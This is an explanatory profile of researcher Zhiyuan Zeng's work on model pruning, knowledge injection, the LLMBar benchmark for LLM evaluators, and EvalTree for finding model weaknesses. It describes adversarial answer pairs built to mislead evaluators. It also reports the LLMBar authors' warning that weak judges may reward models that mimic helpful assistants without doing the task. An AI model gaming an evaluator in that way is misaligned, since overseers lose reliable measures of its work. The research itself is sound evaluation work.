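# Zhiyuan Zeng: education, research on language models as evaluators, and later work

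## Who is Zhiyuan Zeng, and what is documented about the career?

Zhiyuan Zeng is a PhD student at the University of Washington in Seattle who works on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Zeng is first author of LLMBar (2023), a test of whether language models can judge which of two answers follows an instruction. Zeng's later work includes EvalTree, a method for finding what a model is bad at, and RLVE, a way to train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

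Much of this work concerns how to tell a good answer from a bad one. People can judge answers, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model instead. An LLM evaluator is a large language model together with its prompt (the text that sets its task), used to judge what language models write. The same model with a different prompt is therefore a different evaluator. The LLMBar paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), describes the usual arrangement, in which the evaluator receives one instruction and two answers and picks one.

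LLMBar is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items for measuring and comparing models. It is for meta-evaluation, which tests an evaluator by comparing its judgments with human labels that the researchers trust. In LLMBar, those judgments are about instruction following, meaning whether an answer does what the instruction asks and meets its stated requirements. An answer can sound polished and friendly without following the instruction.

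A reward model also scores outputs, but it learns to do this from preference data, typically records of which of two answers a person liked better. Developers often use its scores for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that get a higher reward. If wrong answers get higher scores, the trained model will favour them too. For some problems, developers can instead use a verifiable environment, a program that generates problems and checks the answers by algorithm, so no person or model has to assess them.

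### Education and positions

Zeng studied in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In summer 2023, Zeng was a visiting undergraduate in Danqi Chen's group at Princeton University. According to Chen's list of former members, Zeng's next step was a PhD at Washington.

One of Zeng's two advisers there is Pang Wei Koh, an assistant professor at the Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. A copy of Koh's web page lists Zeng as a current PhD student, advised jointly with Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who runs H2lab and whose University of Washington page describes research mainly on natural language processing and language modelling. The copy is undated, but Koh is recruiting on it for 2025–2026 and expects a paper in *Nature* in 2026, so it probably dates from around the start of 2026. Koh's publication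 list includes EvalTree, RLVE and Olmo 3, a language-model project with dozens of authors, including Zeng. It also includes a 2025 paper on controlling the information in long texts, which Zeng wrote with Koh, Chen and others, so the connection with Princeton continued after the summer.

Little else about Zeng's career is documented. Neither Chen's list nor Koh's includes a date for Zeng's Tsinghua degree, a start date for the PhD, or any internship. Both advisers co-authored EvalTree, which came out in March 2025, so Zeng was working with them by then. Any change of position in 2026 is undocumented.

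Several researchers are named Zhiyuan Zeng. The *Zhiyuan Zeng* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, separates out four others but leaves the remaining papers unsorted, so LLMBar appears alongside papers on antennas and e-commerce search. The researcher most easily confused with this Zeng is at Fudan University in Shanghai, was formerly at Tianjin University, and, judging by the csauthors.net entry *Zhiyuan Zeng*, also publishes on language models, reward models and reinforcement learning. Underline's speaker page *Zhiyuan Zeng* describes a Tianjin master's student who is almost certainly the Fudan researcher, since the talks match. It is unconfirmed which Zhiyuan Zeng worked on HarnessDev, a 2026 report, or on KNIFE, a 2022 paper about training models with written explanations.

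The Tsinghua email address that Zeng used on LLMBar also appears on two Tsinghua papers from May 2023 and on Sheared LLaMA, from October 2023. This is stronger evidence than a matching name that the same person worked on all four papers.

### The Tsinghua papers

Zeng shared first authorship of both Tsinghua papers with Zhengyan Zhang, of the university's natural language processing group. In *Plug-and-Play Knowledge Injection for Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues aimed to add knowledge to a language model after training, without changing any of its parameters. A language model can do better on factual tasks if it draws on a knowledge base such as Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. Existing methods mostly added this knowledge during training, so a new knowledge base meant training again. For LUKE and KEPLER, two models trained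 this way, training took more than 3,000 hours of GPU time.

Their method, map-tuning, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for things inside a model. Each entity in the knowledge base has an embedding *e*, and each word (or piece of a word) that the language model reads has one too, but the two sets live in different spaces. Map-tuning learns a conversion from the first space to the second:

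M(*e*) = W*e* + b

Here W is a matrix and b is a vector, and together they have fewer than 100,000 parameters. When a text mentions an entity, the converted embedding goes into the model's input just before the mention, separated from it by a slash. To train W and b, the researchers hid the names of entities in Wikipedia text and adjusted the conversion to make the frozen model, BERT, better at filling them in. Training took 12 hours on one GPU.

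The team then plugged the result into BERT models already fine-tuned (trained further) for particular tasks. On EntityQuestions, a set of questions about entities, the standard fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.0%. Other gains were small, such as 0.6 points on one test of classifying relations, and the same model's score on a test of classifying entities fell from 77.5 to 76.6. Existing methods did worse under these conditions and often hurt the model, except that retrieving a description of the entity and adding it to the input raised EntityQuestions accuracy to 69.5%. However, that description contained the exact answer for 62% of the test questions. Once the researchers removed those questions, retrieval kept only a slight lead for this model and hurt the others considerably.

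A second version of map-tuning trains the conversion on the task itself, still without changing the model, and it reached 58.9% on EntityQuestions. It also helped a classifier trained on Wikipedia text handle biomedical text, where a plugin for a medical knowledge base raised its score from 76.7 to 81.2. A model fine-tuned directly on biomedical text scored 78.6.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the approach assumes people fine-tune a model for each task, which is often unnecessary with very large models. This concern was reasonable in 2023 and has since become more serious. Unlike most of Zeng's early work, the paper specifies who did what. Zeng was in charge of the plug-and-play and fine-tuning experiments and wrote the first draft with Zhang.

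The other Tsinghua paper, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), is by much the same team. It examines whether the neurons of a Transformer, the design behind most language models, form groups that each handle one function, roughly as regions of the brain do. The team measured how well each neuron's activity separated the two answers to each of 576 small yes-or-no tasks. Of these tasks, 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved recognising true facts, and 8 came from standard language tests.

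Next they looked at where the specialised neurons were. One of their two models, Switch Transformer, is built with blocks of neurons called experts and uses only some of them for any given input. The other, T5, has no experts, so the researchers grouped its neurons into 16 after training, without changing any parameters. In both models, neurons specialised in the same function tended to be in the same experts.

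To test whether a model relies on these blocks, which clustering alone would not prove, the team perturbed the 3% of experts most tied to a function. Performance on that function fell close to random guessing, a larger drop than from perturbing the same number of specialised neurons chosen individually. The experts' functions had largely settled after about 15% of the training steps, against about 75% for individual neurons, which suggests that the coarse layout forms before the detail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their three categories of function are coarse and overlap, and some neurons performed well on both factual and task-related problems.

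*Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training* (2024) is probably a third paper from this collaboration. dblp lists a Zhiyuan Zeng on it, and eight of the nine co-authors are also on the modularity paper.

### The Princeton papers

Two papers Zeng wrote with Chen came out in October 2023, soon after the summer visit, and later appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. Both still list Tsinghua as Zeng's affiliation.

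Zeng was third of four authors on *Sheared LLaMA*, after Mengzhou Xia and Tianyu Gao, then PhD students at Princeton, and before Chen. Even a small language model is expensive to train from scratch, so Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut down a larger one, LLaMA2-7B, from 7 billion parameters to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion.

They first chose the shape of the small model, copying it from existing models that were known to run efficiently. Every removable part of the large model, such as a layer or an attention head (a unit that relates words in a text to one another), then got a mask *z*, where 0 means remove and 1 means keep. Training adjusted the masks and the model's weights together, with a penalty for missing the target shape. For the attention heads in one layer, with a target of H heads, the penalty was:

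λ(Σ*z* − H) + φ(Σ*z* − H)²

The multipliers λ and φ also changed during training, in the direction that made a miss more costly.

Pruning damages a model, so Xia and colleagues followed it with a longer round of ordinary training, on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The pruned model recovered unevenly. It did better on computer code from GitHub than they would expect of a model of that size trained from scratch, and much worse on general web text. They therefore shifted the training data toward the types of text on which the model lagged. At regular intervals, they measured the amount Δ by which the model's error on each type exceeded a reference value, multiplied that type's share of the data by exp(Δ), and rescaled the shares to add up to one.

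The pruned 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 over 11 tests, compared with 55.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model of similar size trained on a trillion tokens. The pruned model needed only about 3% of the training budget to match OpenLLaMA-3B-v2. That figure excludes the training of LLaMA2-7B, the larger model that was pruned, on 2 trillion tokens, so the saving depends on having a free larger model to start from. LLaMA2-7B scored well above the pruned model, averaging 64.6.

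Zeng is first author of LLMBar, the other Princeton paper, which Gao and Chen also worked on. The positions below come from the paper and from Chen's Princeton lab page.

| Co-author | Position in 2023 | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|
| Jiatong Yu | Undergraduate at Princeton | Master's student at Princeton |
| Tianyu Gao | PhD student at Princeton | OpenAI; incoming assistant professor at UC San Diego |
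| Yu Meng | PhD student at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, visiting Princeton | Assistant professor at the University of Virginia |
| Tanya Goyal | Postdoctoral researcher at Princeton | Assistant professor at Cornell |
| Danqi Chen | Head of the Princeton group | Head of the Princeton group |

Chen's page is undated and still lists Gao's 2025 doctorate as "expected", so the last column describes roughly 2025. Some of these people may have moved since.

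## What did the Princeton work find about language models as judges?

In 2023, researchers were already testing LLM evaluators against human labels, but people often disagreed about the labels. In AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench, two collections of human preferences between pairs of answers, annotators agreed with one another 66% and 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. In some pairs, neither answer was objectively better. For example, one AlpacaFarm instruction was to write a question that requires a yes or no answer, and the two answers were questions about whether you had lunch today and whether you attended the meeting. The annotator preferred the lunch question, so an evaluator that chose the other one would be marked wrong.

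Zeng and colleagues argued that labels like this cannot show whether an evaluator is reliable when there is a right answer. They built LLMBar from 419 pairs of answers, 100 in a Natural set and 319 in an Adversarial set. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not, and they checked every pair by hand.

### How the pairs were made

The Natural pairs come from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², which combines 15 older preference datasets. Where neither answer was objectively better, the team edited or dropped the item. For example, one instruction asked for the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" to be inverted, but inverting a sentence could mean several things. They reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and changed one of the answers to the correct "Covered with snow were the trees".

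In the Adversarial set, the wrong answer usually looks better than the right one. The largest part of this set, Neighbor, has 134 pairs, which the team made as follows:

1. Take an instruction *I* from an existing dataset, such as a request for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4.
2. Find a neighbouring instruction *I′* in the same dataset, one that is similar but asks for something different. For the cube, this was a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general.
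3. Have a weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B, answer *I*. It gave 144.
4. Take the dataset's existing answer to *I′*, which came from a stronger model or a person. Here it was a fluent explanation of the formula 6*s*².
5. Present both as answers to *I*, with the weak model's answer as the better one.

The rule for choosing the neighbour in step 2 is:

*I′* = argmax sim(*I*, *I″*), over all *I″* in the dataset with sim(*I*, *I″*) < ε

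Here sim uses embeddings to measure how close two instructions are in meaning. The threshold ε excludes instructions so close that one answer would suit both. In the cube example, the weak model's answer was also wrong, so the authors corrected it to 96. The finished item pairs a bare "96" with an explanation that doesn't include the number.

For the 92 GPTInst pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For the 47 GPTOut pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer meant to look right but be unhelpful or incorrect. The researchers constructed the 46 Manual pairs themselves. In one, "There was an independence referendum" is paired with a long paragraph about Catalonia that never mentions the vote.

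The team also filtered the candidates for difficulty. They ran four ChatGPT-based evaluators on each candidate, with the answers in both orders, and threw it out if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked and edited the rest by hand.

### How LLMBar scores an evaluator

Many evaluators favour an answer because of its position, so Zeng and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Average accuracy is the share of correct choices over both rounds. Positional agreement is the share of pairs for which the evaluator chose the same answer both times.

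Suppose an evaluator sees each pair of answers in both orders and always picks the first answer. It gets every pair right once and wrong once, so its accuracy is 50% and its agreement between the two orders is 0%. Random guessing also gives 50% accuracy, but with 50% agreement. On an extra set of addition problems in base 9, ChatGPT scored exactly 50% with 0% agreement, so it was choosing purely by position.

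### The prompts and their results

The plain prompt asks only which answer is better. The team compared it with several additions:

- **Rules** tells the evaluator to put precise execution of the instruction first, to mark down answers that contain more or less than it asks for, and to ignore the order of the answers.
- **Metrics** has the model write up to three questions about the instruction before it compares the answers. For a request for three health tips, one question was whether the answer gives exactly three.
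- **Reference**, which came from earlier work, has the model write its own answer first and use it for comparison.
- **Swap** has the model judge the pair in both orders and explain each verdict. If the verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and makes a final choice.

They also tried chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. GPT-4 was the best of their five models, with these results in per cent:

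| Prompt for GPT-4 | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| Rules | 95.5 | 80.8 | 91.0 |
| Rules and chain-of-thought | 94.5 | 76.6 | 87.6 |
| Rules and Swap | 94.5 | 80.1 | 96.0 |
| Rules and Metrics | 93.0 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Rules and Reference | 95.5 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| Rules, Metrics and Reference | 96.0 | 82.8 | 88.2 |

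Rules, the simplest addition, accounted for 7.7 of the 9.7 points that GPT-4 gained on the Adversarial set. With all three additions, accuracy on Neighbor rose from 64.2% to 85.4%, but accuracy on GPTOut fell from 76.6% to 72.3%. The Adversarial score is the average of the four subsets' scores, so the 46 Manual pairs count as much as the 134 Neighbor pairs.

Chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about four points compared with Rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned further towards the more polished answer. The accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 fell by ten points, while LLaMA-2's rose by about two but stayed well below chance.

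The weaker models scored below chance on the Adversarial set. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT scored 32.0% and LLaMA-2 32.6%, so they usually preferred the answer that did not follow the instruction. The full set of additions to the prompt raised their scores only to 38.9% and 43.4%. Strong and weak evaluators had scored similarly on MT-Bench and two other older test sets, so a researcher relying on those sets might have chosen the cheaper model.

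Reward models had the same problem. Two from AlpacaFarm scored 68% and 70% on the Natural set, but only 31.1% and 38.0% on the Adversarial set. SteamSHP, a model trained to choose between two answers, also scored 31.1% on the Adversarial set, although its positional agreement (how often it chose the same answer when the order was swapped) was 88.8%.

Zeng and colleagues warned that without careful testing of evaluators, researchers might advance models that are good at mimicking effective assistants rather than doing the task. This is the closest the paper comes to a concern about AI safety. The warning comes from six authors jointly, so we can't tell from it what Zeng in particular thinks about AI safety.

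### Weak points in the evidence

Zeng and colleagues used a small sample of 80 items for the human comparison. Two of the paper's authors labelled each item, and those who had curated the benchmark took no part because they knew the answers. The labellers agreed on 57 of 60 Adversarial items (95%) and 18 of 20 Natural items (90%), so a single item changes the Natural figure by five points.

Agreement is also different from accuracy, because when two people disagree about which of two answers is better, one of them is right. If the labellers were right whenever they agreed, their average accuracy on the Adversarial items was 97.5%, so GPT-4's shortfall would be larger than the paper's figures suggest. GPT-4's 96% accuracy on the Natural set does not mean that it judged better than people, even though it is higher than the human agreement rate.

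ChatGPT's low score is partly a result of the filter, which removed candidates that ChatGPT tended to get right. LLaMA-2 had no role in the filtering and scored about the same, which suggests that the weakness was more general, although items that one model gets wrong may well be hard for similar models.

GPT-4 might have the opposite advantage, since it wrote the misleading answers in GPTOut. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged this and left it for later work. The scores show no sign of a large advantage, because GPTOut was GPT-4's worst subset with the full set of additions.

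LLMBar covers only single exchanges, so it does not measure how well an evaluator judges a long conversation. It also does not test for toxic output, and Zeng and coauthors acknowledged that its instructions could be more varied.

### Do the prompts work elsewhere?

One of the Rules penalises answers that contain more or less than the instruction requires, and some of LLMBar's misleading answers have this flaw. The prompts might therefore work better on the benchmark than for judging in general.

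Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) objected in *ReIFE*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, that LLMBar had compared prompts on only five models, too few to know whether an improvement would carry over to others. They tested 25 open models with each of 15 ways of prompting, 375 combinations in all, on four datasets: the two LLMBar sets, MT-Bench, and InstruSum, which concerns summaries written to particular requirements.

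Liu and colleagues used a baseline prompt from LLMBar that already included rules against bias. Adding Metrics and Reference raised the average accuracy across models on LLMBar's Adversarial set from 53.5% to 58.3% and on its Natural set from 74.7% to 76.6%. But average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.0% on MT-Bench and from 66.0% to 65.6% on InstruSum. The combination worked better with stronger models. When they paired each prompt with its best model for each dataset, the combination beat the baseline on all four.

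Their objection mattered for comparing prompts but not models. The ranking of models hardly depended on the prompt, with a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the baseline prompt and their averages over all 15 prompts. The ranking of prompts depended more on the model. The prompt with the best average, which has the evaluator consider each answer separately before comparing them, came only seventh when each prompt was scored with its best model.

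The results of this larger test were consistent with LLMBar's finding on chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought made no difference on the Adversarial set and slightly lowered the average over all four datasets. Having several copies of a model debate the verdict also did worse than the baseline, as it had for GPT-4 in the LLMBar paper.

Other researchers used LLMBar to test reward models. Zeng and colleagues refer readers to RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark by Nathan Lambert and others, for results on a much wider range of reward models than they tested themselves. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, one of Zeng's PhD advisers, co-authored RewardBench.

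### How newer models score

LLMBar's main results are for models from 2023. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the Adversarial set. The studies used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Model | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 82.8 | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84.5 | Liu and colleagues |
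| o1-mini | 88.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3 | Wen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | Wen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | Wen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | 88.1 | Wen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | Wen and colleagues |

Reward models improved the most. The Skywork model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored about 50 points higher than the better of the two AlpacaFarm models. Wen and colleagues described LLMBar as approaching saturation, meaning that it is becoming too easy to show differences between good evaluators. They did not report LLMBar scores for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1, which they tested on their own benchmark, so the best models at the time could probably do better than the table shows.

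The Adversarial set is still hard for some small models. *VERA* (2026), an October paper on periodically updating an evaluator, reports scores of 65.0% for an 8-billion-parameter evaluator and 70.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The best competing training methods scored 59.6% and 57.1%, respectively.

An evaluator that scores well on LLMBar may still do poorly on harder judgments. IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions, some with long conversations or standing instructions from a developer, and about seven answers to each. The evaluator ranks the answers, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the human one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When evaluators had a checklist of the instruction's requirements, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.61 and people scored 0.76. Without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.51. The Skywork reward model, which had almost matched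 Gemini 3 Flash on LLMBar, scored 0.13.

This difference matters for training, because RL often requires a ranking of several similar answers. LLMBar only tests whether an evaluator can choose the right answer over a wrong one. Wen and colleagues also had evaluators pick the best of eight answers to new instructions. IF-RewardBench scores predicted success at this task better than LLMBar scores did.

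### Doubts about the labels and the mistakes

LLMBar dealt with unreliable human labels by using items with a clear right answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tried to do without human labels. They gave evaluators six answers to each of 650 questions and measured how often swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict. Across 13 models, this inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar's Adversarial set.

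Checking consistency is therefore an easy way to find poor evaluators, but it cannot replace labels, since an evaluator can be as consistent as SteamSHP and still be wrong. Feng and colleagues also reported that people gave conflicting verdicts on 33% of closely matched pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the researchers showed the two orders to different people, so the human figure includes disagreement between people, while the Gemini figure reflects inconsistency within one model.

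One of their results supports the idea behind Metrics. When an evaluator wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair, its inconsistency fell by 16%.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) credited LLMBar with being the first meta-evaluation benchmark for instruction following, but objected that its failures are artificial. This is a fair criticism of Neighbor in particular, where the wrong answer is a good answer to a different question, a mistake a capable model would rarely make on its own. They also argued that choosing between whole answers no longer matches how researchers use evaluators, since they often have them check an answer against one criterion at a time.

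RubricEval contains 3,486 such checks, on answers that models produced normally. It uses balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to criteria that the answer meets and criteria that it fails, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard part.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard part, with 84.8%, but its ranking is suspect because it helped produce the labels there, which are verdicts on which it and another model, DeepSeek-R1, agreed. People who checked 160 labels from across the benchmark agreed with 85% of them. The mistakes in RubricEval are more realistic than those in LLMBar, but its labels are less reliable.

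RubricEval also complicates the finding on chain-of-thought. Explaining before giving a verdict raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.0% to 77.4%. The task may explain the difference from LLMBar, since a single criterion is something definite to check, whereas polished writing can more easily affect a comparison of whole answers.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Wen and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in GLM-4.6, its ranking score fell from 0.42 to 0.28 with a checklist, but only from 0.27 to 0.25 without one. Qwen3-32B did not show this pattern. On a narrower classification task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), reducing evaluators' reasoning effort lowered their accuracy only from 96.5% to 96.4%, and it made almost no difference on the ambiguous items, where accuracy was about 64%.

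## How does EvalTree find what a model is bad at?

A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't show developers which abilities to improve. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for automatically finding a language model's weaknesses. Zeng wrote the paper with Yizhong Wang and both PhD advisers, and it appeared at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. The method takes a model's result on every item of an existing benchmark and produces a weakness profile, which is a list, in ordinary language, of the abilities the model is weak in.

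### Building the tree

EvalTree sorts the benchmark's items into a capability tree. Each node is a group of items that need a similar ability, and its children are smaller groups that need more specific ones. There are four steps:

1. **Label the items.** GPT-4o mini reads each item with a reference answer and writes a phrase for the skill it requires. The prompt tells it to leave out the details of the question.
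2. **Compare the labels.** A separate model converts each phrase to an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together.
3. **Group the items.** K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides all the items into groups. EvalTree tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score, which is high when items are close to their own group and far from the others. It then divides each group in the same way, and stops when no division has a positive score.
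4. **Describe the nodes.** Working up from the individual items, GPT-4o mini summarises the descriptions of each node's children in a single phrase.

None of these steps uses the results of the model under test, so the same tree can serve for many models.

### Choosing the weak nodes

A model may do badly on a small group of items by chance, so EvalTree applies a binomial test to each node. The user chooses a threshold τ, such as 50% accuracy. If the model got *k* of a node's *n* items right, the test calculates:

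P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) τ^*i* (1 − τ)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

P is the probability that the model would get *k* or fewer answers right if its true accuracy were τ. The node counts as weak if P is below 0.05.

EvalTree reports a weak node only if it has at least 5 items and every child with at least 20 items is weak too. Otherwise it moves down and examines the children. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 50%:

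| Node | Items | Correct | P | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50 | 17 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Basic operations (child) | 25 | 13 | 0.655 | No |
| Abstract algebra (child) | 25 | 4 | 0.0005 | Yes |

The model is weak at algebra overall but handles basic operations well enough, so EvalTree reports only abstract algebra, provided the model is also weak at any large children of that node.

A tree has many nodes, so some will look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and suggested that users account for it when choosing τ. A lower τ makes the test stricter, but the user still can't tell how many of the reported weaknesses are likely to be false.

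### How accurate are the profiles?

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff uses a language model to propose 20 possible weaknesses from 50 items that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right. QualEval uses a language model to write a flat list of 20 abilities, then assigns each item to two of them. Both methods then keep the abilities with the lowest scores.

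The first comparison used real models. The researchers made the profiles from 4,000 MATH problems and used another 1,000 to check whether the models did badly at the abilities listed. They did the same with WildChat10K, a set of 10,000 real requests to a chatbot, where the score was how often a judge preferred one small model's answers to another's. The judge saw each pair in both orders, as in LLMBar. The models consistently scored lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree identified.

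Llama 3.1 8B solved 48.7% of the MATH test problems. TextDiff's list of the model's weaknesses included matrices and determinants, on which it scored 60.0%. QualEval's list included "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", which is too vague to act on. EvalTree's list included polynomial equations with complex roots, on which the model scored 16.7%.

Nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses, so this comparison can't show whether a profile has missed any. Zeng and colleagues therefore invented a model with ten known weaknesses. They set its chance of solving an item at 0.7 × *d*^*m*, where *m* is the number of those weaknesses that the item involves and *d* is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. With *d* = 0.2, the chance is 70% for an item that involves none of them and 14% for an item that involves one.

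They then measured how well each profile's items overlapped with those of the true weaknesses. Precision is low if a profile covers items that have nothing to do with the weaknesses, recall is low if it leaves out items that do, and F1 combines the two. These are the results for profiles of ten weaknesses on MATH, with *d* = 0.2:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
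| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The other methods missed less because their descriptions were broad. One of the true weaknesses was using Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree's profile named the formulas, while TextDiff and QualEval listed only polynomials or equations in general. The authors wrote the ten weaknesses themselves, at several levels of detail, which probably favors a tree over a flat list.

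EvalTree also cost less in language-model use. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much and QualEval about 8 times as much.

A later comparison, *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It ran EvalTree's own code on the results of five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It took 3,000 items from each of four benchmarks, using half to build the trees and half for testing.

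EvalTree doesn't rank weaknesses by severity. It lists them in an order that comes from the layout of the tree. Chen and colleagues treated this order as a ranking and objected that it often did not carry over to new items. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the correlation between the rankings on the two halves was 0.10 to 0.35 for three models and 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the order was never a ranking by severity, the low correlations are weak evidence against EvalTree.

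Their other, fairer measure is how far a model's accuracy on the weak groups falls below its average. TIDE, their own method, found a larger drop than EvalTree in 19 of 20 comparisons. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, EvalTree's weak groups were 4 to 22 points below average and TIDE's were 20 to 33 points below. On the other two benchmarks, which test reading comprehension and social bias, EvalTree's groups were never more than 5 points below average, and two were slightly above it.

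TIDE has a language model propose several ways to divide the items, then keeps the one that best matches the models' successes and failures. EvalTree instead groups items only by the meaning of their labels, but two problems with similar labels may not be equally hard for a model. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, make the same objection to grouping by meaning in general. Zeng and colleagues had listed trees that depend on the model as future work.

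But using the model's behaviour does not guarantee a better result. *SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built its tree from a language model's critiques of the tested model's answers. In the TIDE comparison, EvalTree found a larger drop than SkillVerse in 16 of the 19 cases where both had a result.

### Does training on the weaknesses help?

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a profile helps developers improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini write 128 practice problems with solutions, each aimed at a weakness picked at random from the profile, and trained the model on them. For comparison, they made the same amount of data from the other methods' profiles and from a general description of the benchmark's subject.

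EvalTree's data helped most. Averaged over five training runs, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from the general description. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's accuracy on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, rose from 29.2% to 36.9%, also averaged over five runs. EvalTree's data even helped slightly more than problems taken directly from the benchmark.

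How the researchers built the tree mattered for code but not for maths. When they used a clustering algorithm that merges items from the bottom up, accuracy was 52.9% on MATH but only 33.4% on DS-1000.

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, ran an independent test at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They diagnosed four small models on finance and legal questions, then trained each on about 1,000 examples chosen by EvalTree, by their own method (CRAFT) or at random from the same field. Average scores on 13 other benchmarks were:

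| Model | Field | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Legal | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Legal | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Legal | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

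EvalTree's data beat random data in five of the eight cases, and by only about 0.7 points on average across all eight. This result supports targeted training much less strongly than the original experiment did. One possible reason is that Zeng and colleagues tested the trained models on held-out items from the same benchmark, while Gupta and colleagues diagnosed models on long answers and tested them on different benchmarks in other formats, such as multiple choice. The benefit of an EvalTree profile may not extend far beyond the kind of item used to make it.

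CRAFT's advantage over EvalTree suggests another reason. EvalTree groups whole questions, so it can show that a model does badly on a type of problem but not which part of the answer went wrong. In a maths problem, the model might have chosen the wrong equation, made an arithmetic error or left out the units, and each mistake calls for different training. CRAFT groups the individual criteria for grading an answer, so it needs a benchmark that has them.

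### What EvalTree found in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes. A visitor sees two models' answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 of these requests and ranked 64 models at each node, then looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low.

Two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 at a node that EvalTree described as inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts. Many of the requests there were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the node's requests, compared with 4.7% across the whole dataset, and the true shares are probably higher because the tool misses some toxic text.

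The researchers then looked at votes between a toxic answer and a non-toxic one, which was often a refusal. Voters preferred the toxic answer 50.9% of the time across the dataset, but 86.8% of the time at this node, where they preferred the non-toxic answer only 2.6% of the time. The node's percentages match 33 and 1 out of 38 votes, so the sample may be small.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked low at this node because of a flaw in the evaluation, since voters were rewarding behaviour that developers try to prevent. A low rank therefore need not mean low ability. Voters did not necessarily like toxic answers, since they may have preferred any answer to a refusal.

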